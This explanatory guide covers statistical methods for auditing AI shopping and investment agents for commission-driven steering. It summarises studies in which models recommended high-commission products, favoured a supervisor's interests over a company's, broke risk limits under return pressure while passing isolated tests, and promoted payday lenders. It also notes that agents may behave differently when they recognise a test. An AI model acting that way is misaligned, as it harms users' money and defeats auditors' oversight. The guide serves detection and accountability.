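| The operator's own funds | Their share of new money, compared with similar funds on the menu | Management fees |
| Excess cash | Cash beyond what the user needs, and the interest it pays | Interest on lending it out |
| Frequent trading | Purchases in a year divided by the average account value | Payment for order flow |
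| Unsuitable risk | Share of portfolios that break limits set by the user's circumstances | Higher fees on complex products |

### Why returns are a weak test

The user cares most about returns, but returns are a poor way to detect steering. Suppose steering costs users 0.5% a year. Even without it, an account's return might differ from its benchmark, such as an index with the same mix of shares and bonds, with a standard deviation of 5% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the 5% level, the auditor needs:

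n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 5 / 0.5]² = 784 account-years

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The auditor could follow 784 accounts for one year or 98 accounts for eight years, as long as the account-years are independent.

Accounts run by the same agent are unlikely to be independent, because they probably hold similar assets. If the agent likes technology shares, a bad year for technology will hurt most of its users at once. When the correlation between any two accounts' deviations is ρ, n accounts supply only as much information as this number of independent ones:

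n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.2 between accounts, 784 accounts provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and even a million accounts would provide no more. At that rate, the auditor would need about 157 years of data to get the equivalent of 784 independent accounts. A disloyal agent could also pass by luck if it chose an expensive technology fund, which will beat the benchmark in a good year for technology.

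An auditor can find the same loss immediately by checking fees. If the agent bought an index fund that charges 0.55% when another fund charged 0.05% for the same index, one account statement is enough to show that the user is paying an extra 0.5% a year. Larger losses are also hard to detect from returns. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households in which portfolios chosen with an adviser cost about 1.5 percentage points a year more than comparable lifecycle funds. Detecting that gap from returns would take about 87 independent account-years.

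### Bonds that were worse for the client and better for the broker

Egan studied the market for reverse convertible bonds, where fees and products were unusually easy to compare. These bonds pay a fixed rate of interest, but if the price of a particular share falls far enough, the investor gets shares back instead of the full sum invested. Banks often issued two of these bonds on the same day with the same price and repayment terms but different interest rates, so the bond with the lower rate was a dominated choice.

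In June 2008, for example, JPMorgan issued two bonds whose repayment depended on Microsoft's share price. One paid 11.25% and the other 9%. JPMorgan paid brokers a 2.15% commission for selling the better bond and 3.09% for the worse one. On a $10,000 sale of the worse bond, the client received $225 less in interest and the broker earned $94 more. Customers bought over ten times as much of the worse bond.

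An earlier draft, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014), found that of 3,066 bonds issued in the US between 2008 and 2012, 142 either dominated or were dominated by another. On average, the worse bonds paid 1.6 percentage points less interest and earned brokers 1.12 percentage points more commission, and customers bought 16% more of them.

Poor searching alone would not produce this pattern. If customers came across the bonds at random, anyone who found the better one would buy it, while some who found the worse one would keep looking. The better bond should therefore sell more. Customers also had no reason to prefer a bond with a high commission, because the bank paid the commission. Egan concludes that brokers directed customers towards the bonds that paid higher commissions.

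However, his data show how much of each bond sold but not which bonds each broker could offer, so a broker who sold the 9% bond may not have had access to the other. An auditor can check which options an AI agent had if its log includes the ones it rejected. Egan also estimates that aligning brokers' pay with their clients' interests would raise risk-adjusted returns by only 0.8 points, because customers would still find it hard to search for the best bond.

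### Cash that earned the adviser interest

A robo-adviser is a service that builds and manages a portfolio automatically. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees. The service kept part of clients' portfolios in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

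Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, clients would earn less for the same level of risk by holding this much cash. Yet from 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that it set the amount through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology." The SEC's head of enforcement said Schwab actually based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. In a release quoted by Retirement Income Journal, the company said the investigation concerned "historical disclosures" about the product. The case is strong evidence about motive because the investigators had internal documents. The charge was that Schwab failed to disclose what it knew, so the case doesn't establish that advisers are barred from profiting from clients' cash.

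An outsider can still measure what the cash costs. The simplest part is the interest the user misses:

cost = cash × (yield on a money market fund − interest paid)

A money market fund holds very safe short-term debt, so it is a fair substitute for cash. If an agent keeps 10% of a $20,000 account in cash that pays 0.5% while money market funds yield 3.2%, the user loses $54 a year, or 0.27% of the account. Schwab's comparison page lists an advisory fee of 0.25% at two rivals, Betterment and Wealthfront, so a "free" agent that treated cash this way would cost the user slightly more than that fee.

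Schwab still requires clients of its robo-adviser to hold some cash, but now sets the interest rate on it each month to match the yield on one of its money market funds (3.21% from June 2026). By the formula above, the cost of holding that cash instead of the fund is now about zero. Clients could still be holding too much cash. To test that, the auditor would replace the excess with a mix of shares and bonds that leaves the portfolio's overall risk unchanged, then compare the expected returns. This comparison is less certain than the first calculation because it depends on forecasts.

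### Count the trades

Trading too often to generate income is known as churning. The auditor can estimate what it costs by multiplying turnover, the last calculation but one in the table of signs, by the cost of buying and later selling:

annual trading cost = (purchases in the year / average account value) × round-trip cost

If an agent buys $30,000 of shares in a year for an account that averages $5,000, the account's turnover is 6. At a round-trip cost of 0.3%, trading costs the user 1.8% of the account's average value a year, or $90, which the account has to earn for the user to break even.

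Some of those trades may have been necessary. The auditor can work out how many by simulating a simple rule on the same account, such as rebalancing whenever a holding drifts five percentage points from its target. If the rule would have required only $2,000 of purchases, it leaves $28,000 unexplained. The agent may have been following the user's instructions or reacting to news. Comparing accounts with and without payment for order flow, as in the test for same-day reversals, would help show whether the payments led to the extra purchases.

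### What models prefer when nobody pays

Language models favour certain investments even when no operator has an interest in them. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 16,200 requests to seven models, five times each. The requests covered shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. The models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft shares and Vanguard's funds, and instructions meant to reduce the bias did not remove it.

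The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recommended product gets the same amount of money and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The average was 0.93. This doesn't show that users lost anything, because a model that recommends Vanguard's funds to everyone may be giving good advice if those funds are cheap. The index also leaves out products that a model never mentions. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds in all its answers, and would have scored 0 if it had spread the money evenly among them.

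Other inherited preferences are harder to justify. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against the trend, and often stuck to their first judgement despite evidence against it. The review *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which US-trained models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms.

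Models may also tailor their recommendations too little to the client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 products. They fitted simpler statistical models to see which facts about the client best predicted the recommended portfolio. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, far more than age or investment period, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of facts. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four models it also made them more alike across clients.

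All of these are failures of care, but they can mislead an auditor who is looking for disloyalty. If Vanguard paid an agent's operator, the agent's preference for Vanguard would look like steering, although it existed before the payment. An operator could also seek payments from whichever fund company its model already favoured, and earn money without changing any recommendations.

### What changes when someone gains

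There is less evidence on how models respond to pay. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) had four small reasoning models play an investment adviser who earns commission. The product with the highest commission had the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. Nobody told the models to mislead the investor, yet all four sometimes recommended that product. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers.

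*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested larger models in a fictional company instead of with private investors. In 5,757 trials, eight frontier models recommended whether the company should make investments that cost money now and pay off later. Their recommendations followed the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even when this hurt the company. A model that puts its supervisor ahead of the company might also put its operator ahead of the user, but the experiment didn't test that.

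A return target can distort an agent's choices without any payment. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage a portfolio for 30 rounds under a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. In one version the return target rose every ten rounds, and in the matched control it stayed the same. No model broke the limit in the control or in the first ten rounds. In the ten rounds after the target became too high to reach within the limit, an average of 87.5% of trades broke the limit. GPT-5.4 broke the limit every time, but an auditor who used only one-off portfolio tasks would have cleared it, because it broke the rules in only 0.3% of those tasks when tested on them separately.

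Models resisted some kinds of pressure. In the one-off tasks, all eight models refused when a user asked outright for a trade that exceeded the limit. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that models kept warning investors who were already enthusiastic about a fraudulent scheme, and that they spotted fraud better than people did. These results are reassuring about pressure from users, but an operator's pay is a different influence, and many models promoted sponsored payday lenders to people in financial distress in the trials that Maier and colleagues repeated.

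### Test the agent with near-identical funds

None of these investment experiments varied at random which of several equivalent funds paid the operator. An auditor can do so as follows:

1. Write a range of client profiles, in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether the client needs the money in two years or in 30.
2. Build a menu with three funds that follow the same index and charge the same fee. Add a bond fund, a money market fund and something too risky for most of the clients.
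3. For each run, draw at random which of the three index funds pays the operator, and shuffle the menu. In some runs, none of them should pay.
4. Repeat every combination several times.
5. Record which index fund the agent buys and whether the whole portfolio suits the client.

Repeating a question matters because a model may answer it differently each time. For the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), researchers gave two older OpenAI models the same prompt 100 times each, asking them to divide savings among eleven products. One model gave its most common answer 32 times, and the other gave its most common answer only 16 times.

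Suppose the agent buys one of the three index funds in every run, with these results:

| Fund | Chosen when no fund pays | Chosen when this fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 38% |
| C | 15% | 27% |
| Average | 33.3% | 45% |

The agent's inherited preference for A doesn't affect the test, because each fund is the paying one in a third of the runs. An agent that ignored payments would choose the paying fund 33.3% of the time, however strongly it preferred A. This agent chose it 45% of the time, and the extra 11.7 points are a response to the operator's pay. With 600 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% is about 41% to 49%, which excludes 33.3%. Repeated runs with the same client are not fully independent, so using many clients with a few repeats each is better.

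Clients lose nothing in this test because the funds are equivalent, so the auditor should repeat it with the paying fund charging 0.1%, 0.25% and then 0.5% more than the others. If every client has $10,000 invested and the agent still moves 12% of them to the paying fund at the highest fee, each client it moves loses $50 a year. The average loss across all clients would be only $6, so the auditor should report both figures.

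The auditor should write the suitability rules before seeing any results. Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the exact portfolio for a client, so the rules should cover only clear mistakes. For example, money for a house deposit next year shouldn't be in shares, even if the client says they love risk. The auditor can then set up half the runs so that the operator earns money from the risky product. If 6% of portfolios are unsuitable without the payment and 14% with it, the 6% is a failure of care and the other 8 percentage points are evidence of disloyalty. With 500 runs on each side, the confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 12 points.

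The profiles should contain whatever the real agent would know. Owens and Law report that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, a financial technology company, to offer guidance based on users' income, debts and spending. If an agent can see that a user has credit card debt at 22% interest, putting the user's spare cash into a share fund is hard to justify.

### Good reasons to pay more

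A user may be right to keep an expensive fund because selling it would trigger tax. Suppose a $10,000 holding includes a $4,000 gain taxed at 15%. Switching to a fund with an annual fee 0.5 percentage points lower would save $50 a year but cost $600 in tax immediately, so the user would need about 12 years to recover the money. (The true figure may be lower, since the user might have to pay some of that tax eventually.) Tax doesn't justify putting new money into the expensive fund. It also doesn't justify keeping the fund in a retirement account where switching triggers no tax, so an agent that does this must have another reason.

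Taxes can also explain frequent trading. To reduce the user's tax bill, some services sell investments that have lost value and buy similar ones. The auditor should subtract the tax saved from the trading cost before calling the trades excessive.

Better service, such as an adviser who answers the phone at night, can justify a higher total price. But if everyone who uses an agent gets the same service, it doesn't explain why some hold the 0.55% fund and others the 0.05% one. The auditor should compare operators by the total that users pay, including fund fees and interest lost on cash. Within one operator, the auditor should compare funds by their fees alone, unless a fund comes with its own service.

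Risk is the hardest reason to assess, because two funds with similar names may hold different assets. The more expensive fund might protect against currency movements or hold bonds that are less likely to default. The auditor can compare the funds' holdings and how much their values have fluctuated. If the holdings are almost the same, lower risk can't explain the higher fee. If they differ, the auditor can offer the agent a cheaper fund with the same protection and see whether it switches.

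## Decide how much evidence is enough

The index-fund test used 600 runs, and the grinder audit needed 400 on each side. An auditor should work out such numbers before starting.

### Calculate the number of tasks

Suppose an agent chooses a sponsored product in 20% of tasks when no product pays a commission (p₁), and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25% when some do (p₂). If the two versions of the test use different tasks, each version needs this many:

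n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the same as in the calculation for returns. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so detecting a rise to 22.5% takes about 4,200 tasks per version.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but twenty requests for kettles would be correlated, because an agent that favors one sponsored kettle may choose it in most of them. When tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, which raises the requirement to about 3,160 tasks per version. If each group appears in only one version, an auditor who ignores the grouping will raise false alarms about 25% of the time instead of the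 expected 5%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on a reading test that asks AI models several questions about each passage. The correct confidence interval was three times as wide as the naive one, so the test would have needed about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it seemed. The mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors, and so the width of their confidence intervals, by 40% to 60%.

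Pairing, which means running every task both with and without the commission, can reduce the number of tasks needed. In some tasks the agent will choose the sponsored product both times, perhaps because it is good, and these results cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, about 550 pairs are enough to detect the rise from 20% to 25%. With no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number, and the auditor needs 1,090 pairs. A short pilot can estimate the correlation.

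Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a paired test with 198 questions can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points. Asking each question ten times lowers this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those runs on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2 points.

Repeating a request a few times is still useful if the auditor wants to know how that request turns out. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the average number of different websites ChatGPT showed for a question rose from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three. But a handful of runs is too few to compare two conditions. In simulations for *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to auditing the brands that AI models recommend, five runs of one prompt in each condition detected even a large effect only 15% to 23% of the time.

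### Check repeatedly without raising false alarms

Agents change, so an auditor may want to test them every month. If an honest agent faces 12 independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The auditor could instead run each monthly test at about the 0.4% level (0.05/12). That keeps the yearly risk below 5% but requires about 75% more tasks per test.

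Repeatedly checking one growing set of results has the same problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps recalculating an ordinary p-value as data arrive will eventually reject the null hypothesis, even when it is true.

Betting tests avoid this. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and runs each task with and without the commission. Before each pair, the auditor stakes part of the money on the agent choosing the sponsored product only when there is a commission:

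money after = money before × (1 + λZ)

Here λ is the fraction staked. Z is 1 if the agent chooses the sponsored product only with the commission, −1 if it does so only without the commission, and 0 if the commission makes no difference. With λ = 0.5, six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Sponsored product chosen | Z | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only with the commission | 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | Both times | 0 | $1.50 |
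| 3 | Only with the commission | 1 | $2.25 |
| 4 | Only without the commission | −1 | $1.13 |
| 5 | Only with the commission | 1 | $1.69 |
| 6 | Only with the commission | 1 | $2.53 |

If the commission has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it *ever* reaches $20 is at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop at $20 and report steering at the 5% level. Six more wins in a row would bring the total to $28.83. Statisticians call the money an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

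The auditor must choose each stake before seeing the result. An auditor who staked everything each time would have $32 after five straight wins, but a single loss would leave nothing to bet and end the audit. If tasks come in related groups, the auditor can place one bet on each group's average result, much as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does for groups of related trials.

### Betting tests in practice

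*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms treated two groups of people equally, using data on loan defaults, the US census and health insurance. Running an ordinary test on each new batch of data produced far too many false alarms. Correcting for the number of batches made that test slow to detect unequal treatment, and a test based on betting was usually faster at the same false-alarm rate.

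*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses a betting-based test to check whether an AI provider is overcharging. Providers charge by the token, and a dishonest one could report more tokens than its model generated. The test detected simulated overcharging within about 70 responses and never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), tests that learned how to bet during the audit always detected a provider secretly using a cheaper model, after 78 to 130 queries.

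Shopping audits will usually take longer, because these auditors had access to the model the provider was supposed to use and could calculate or generate what an honest provider would return. For the rise from 20% to 25%, with a correlation of 0.5 and the best possible stake, the money would reach $20 after about 430 pairs on average. About one audit in ten would need more than twice as many. Small effects can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Token Inflation* (2026) added between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens to a provider's reported counts, and a similar test missed the smaller additions over 100 samples.

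### When the model changes during the audit

An update can change what an agent buys, as the Gemini update in ACES did. If the old version shifted 10% of choices towards sponsors and the new one shifts none, an audit that covers both equally will give 5%, which is wrong for both. The auditor should report each version separately.

The betting test remains valid through an update, but a large total then means only that some version steered. An honest period can also delay the alarm. With λ = 0.5, eight wins and eight losses reduce the dollar to 10 cents, and the auditor would need 14 straight wins, instead of eight, to reach $20. The method used by Chugg and colleagues limits these losses by adjusting the stake as results arrive. The auditor can instead start with a new dollar for each version and raise the alarm threshold to $40 for the first, $80 for the next, then $160 and so on. This keeps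 the total risk of a false alarm below 5% however many updates there are.

If the old version is still available, the auditor can give both versions the same requests and compare their behavior. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a betting test for this comparison that ignores changes smaller than a limit the auditor sets in advance.

### Screen many agents, then test again

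Suppose a regulator tests 100 agents, of which five steer. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the regulator retests every agent it flags:

| | Agents that steer | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 5 | 95 |
| Flagged once (expected) | 4 | 4.75 |
| Flagged twice (expected) | 3.2 | 0.24 |

The first test flags about nine agents, fewer than half of which steer. Of those the second test also flags, about 93% steer. Because only about nine agents need the second test, the regulator can make it larger. With about 1,800 unpaired tasks per version, it would have 95% power and would wrongly clear fewer of the agents that steer.

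The second test needs fresh tasks. Some agents will have been flagged by luck, and reanalysing the first results would count that luck twice. The effects measured for flagged agents in the first test will also tend to be too large. Before the second test, the regulator should choose the outcome to measure and the direction of the effect it expects. Fresh tasks won't correct a flawed design, such as a control that differs from the commercial version in style as well as incentive, so it is better if someone else builds the second test.

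If a second test is impossible, the regulator can demand stronger evidence from the first. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers standard corrections that account for every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. With one of them, Holm's method, the strongest result among 100 agents needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less.

### Look within groups of users

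The average can hide an agent that steers only some people, such as those who seem rich. But testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 groups tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Each group also provides much less data. In an unpaired audit with 1,090 tasks per version, a group that makes up a tenth of the tasks has only 109 per version, enough to reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 37%.

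*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine betting tests. The usual correction for 20 groups is to wait until the money in one of them reaches $400. Averaging the money across groups, and stopping when the average reaches $20, is never slower. If the groups are independent, the auditor can also multiply the amounts, which works well when many groups show slight steering but badly when only one group shows any. Twenty groups with $1.20 each give a product of $38, but if one group has $400 and each of the others has 50 cents, the product is less than a tenth of a cent. Bharti and colleagues therefore also construct a test that balances averaging and multiplying.

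Such a test shows that at least one group is affected but not which one. An auditor who then finds a suspicious group should test it again with new users.

### Rare but large losses

Averages are unreliable when most purchases are fine and a few are terrible. Suppose an agent loses users $500 on 0.2% of purchases, all of them $1,500 laptops, and nothing on the others. The average loss is $1 per purchase, but a random sample of 300 purchases has a 55% chance of including none of the bad ones. The auditor would then measure an average loss of zero with no apparent uncertainty.

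Financial auditors have the same problem, and one of their solutions is to sample by value, which gives each dollar spent an equal chance of selection. If the average purchase is $60, the bad laptops account for 0.2% of purchases but 5% of spending, so a sample of 300 drawn this way is almost certain to include some of them. The auditor then works out what share of the price the user lost on each sampled purchase. The average of those shares estimates the share of all spending that users lost, which here is about 1.7%.

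*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of sampling with betting, so the auditor can stop once the estimate is precise enough. The method can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong, and it stops relying on them if they turn out to be poor.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling in proportion to the largest possible error. For an agent's transaction, that would be the most the user could lose. This is sometimes a better weight than the price, because a $20 purchase can start a $40 monthly subscription.

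### Set a tolerable loss in advance

Statistical significance doesn't determine whether a difference is worth acting on. With 100,000 tasks in each version, an auditor would probably find a rise in sponsored choices from 20% to 20.5% statistically significant. If each changed choice costs the user $4, the average loss is 2 cents per purchase. Few users would care, but a regulator might if the agent makes 50 million purchases a year, because users would lose $1 million in total.

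The auditor should decide on a tolerable loss before seeing any results. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling for auditors of US public companies, uses the term "tolerable misstatement" for the equivalent amount. In its example, an auditor can tolerate $50,000 of errors in a $1 million account. The auditor may be reasonably assured that the true total is below that limit if the sample implies errors of $10,000, but if it implies close to $50,000, the risk that the true total exceeds the limit may be too high. Under the standard, auditors should also consider individually checking any item that could exceed the limit by itself.

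Suppose the limit for an agent is an average of 50 cents per purchase in extra losses caused by commissions. The auditor compares the whole confidence interval with the limit:

| 95% interval for the extra loss | Statistically significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 to $1.40 | Yes | Over the limit |
| $0.10 to $0.40 | Yes | Commissions cost users money, but less than the limit |
| −$0.20 to $0.30 | No | Within the limit |
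| −$0.50 to $1.50 | No | Undecided |

An operator could describe either of the last two results as "no evidence of steering", but the last one doesn't rule out a loss three times the limit. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case of an uninformative test. In one setting, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was larger than the agents' entire error, so the experiment could have missed an intervention that made them perfectly accurate.

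Showing that an agent stays within the limit takes a lot of data. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of $10, an audit needs about 3,140 independent pairs to give an honest agent an 80% chance of passing. It needs four times as many for an agent that costs users 25 cents. An operator that wants its agent to pass therefore has a reason to allow a large audit.

The auditor can also monitor the limit continuously with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) does this for elections and certifies a result as soon as the whole interval supports it. The auditor would pass an agent when the whole interval falls below 50 cents.

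Passing an audit covers only the tasks tested and doesn't rule out disloyalty. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass is evidence that no sizeable group gets poor results only if the auditor's search would eventually have found such a group.

### A model audit plan

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors of very large platforms to justify their sample size and sampling method in the audit report. It also expects the sample to allow for changes to the service and for personalisation. A plan written before the audit makes this easier. Here is one for a shopping agent:

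| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Do commissions cost users more than 50 cents per purchase on average? |
| Baseline | The same agent and tasks, with no commissions |
| Tasks | Volunteers' past requests, word for word, in a mock shop |
| Incentive | The product feed lists a commission on products drawn at random |
| Loss | Price paid minus the lowest price among options the volunteer rated at least as good |
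| Screening, if there are many agents | 550 pairs, each from a different volunteer |
| Main test | 4,600 new pairs, ten from each of 460 new volunteers (assumes a correlation of 0.05 within each volunteer's pairs) |
| Verdict | Over the limit, within it or undecided, from the 95% interval |
| Groups of users | Two named in advance, each tested at the 2.5% level; any others need a new test |
| Large losses | Check every purchase that could cost the user over $200 |
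| Updates | Record the version with each run; if it changes, restart the main test |
| Real purchases | Compare with receipts from the same months |
| Afterwards | Betting test on new pairs, with a $40 threshold that doubles at each update |
| Publication | The dated plan, code, raw records and all results |

If an AI model scores any of the results, the auditor can correct for its scoring errors using a sample scored by people. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit.

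### A sample finding

With invented results, the finding might read:

> Commissions cost users of this agent (version 3.1) more than the 50-cent limit. We compared its choices on the same 4,600 requests when some products paid a commission and when none did. It chose the sponsored products 26% of the time with commissions and 20% without. The average loss per purchase rose from $2.40 to $3.50, an increase of $1.10 (95% confidence interval $0.75 to $1.45, allowing for several requests from each volunteer). The increase is probably not due to chance. It is probably not due to product quality either, because we drew the sponsored products at random. We cannot tell whether the operator instructed the agent to favour commissions or the model treats a listed commission as a sign of quality without being told to. The agent may also have recognised the mock shop and behaved differently there, and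 receipts from 300 real purchases were too few to check this. The finding does not cover later versions or untested kinds of product.
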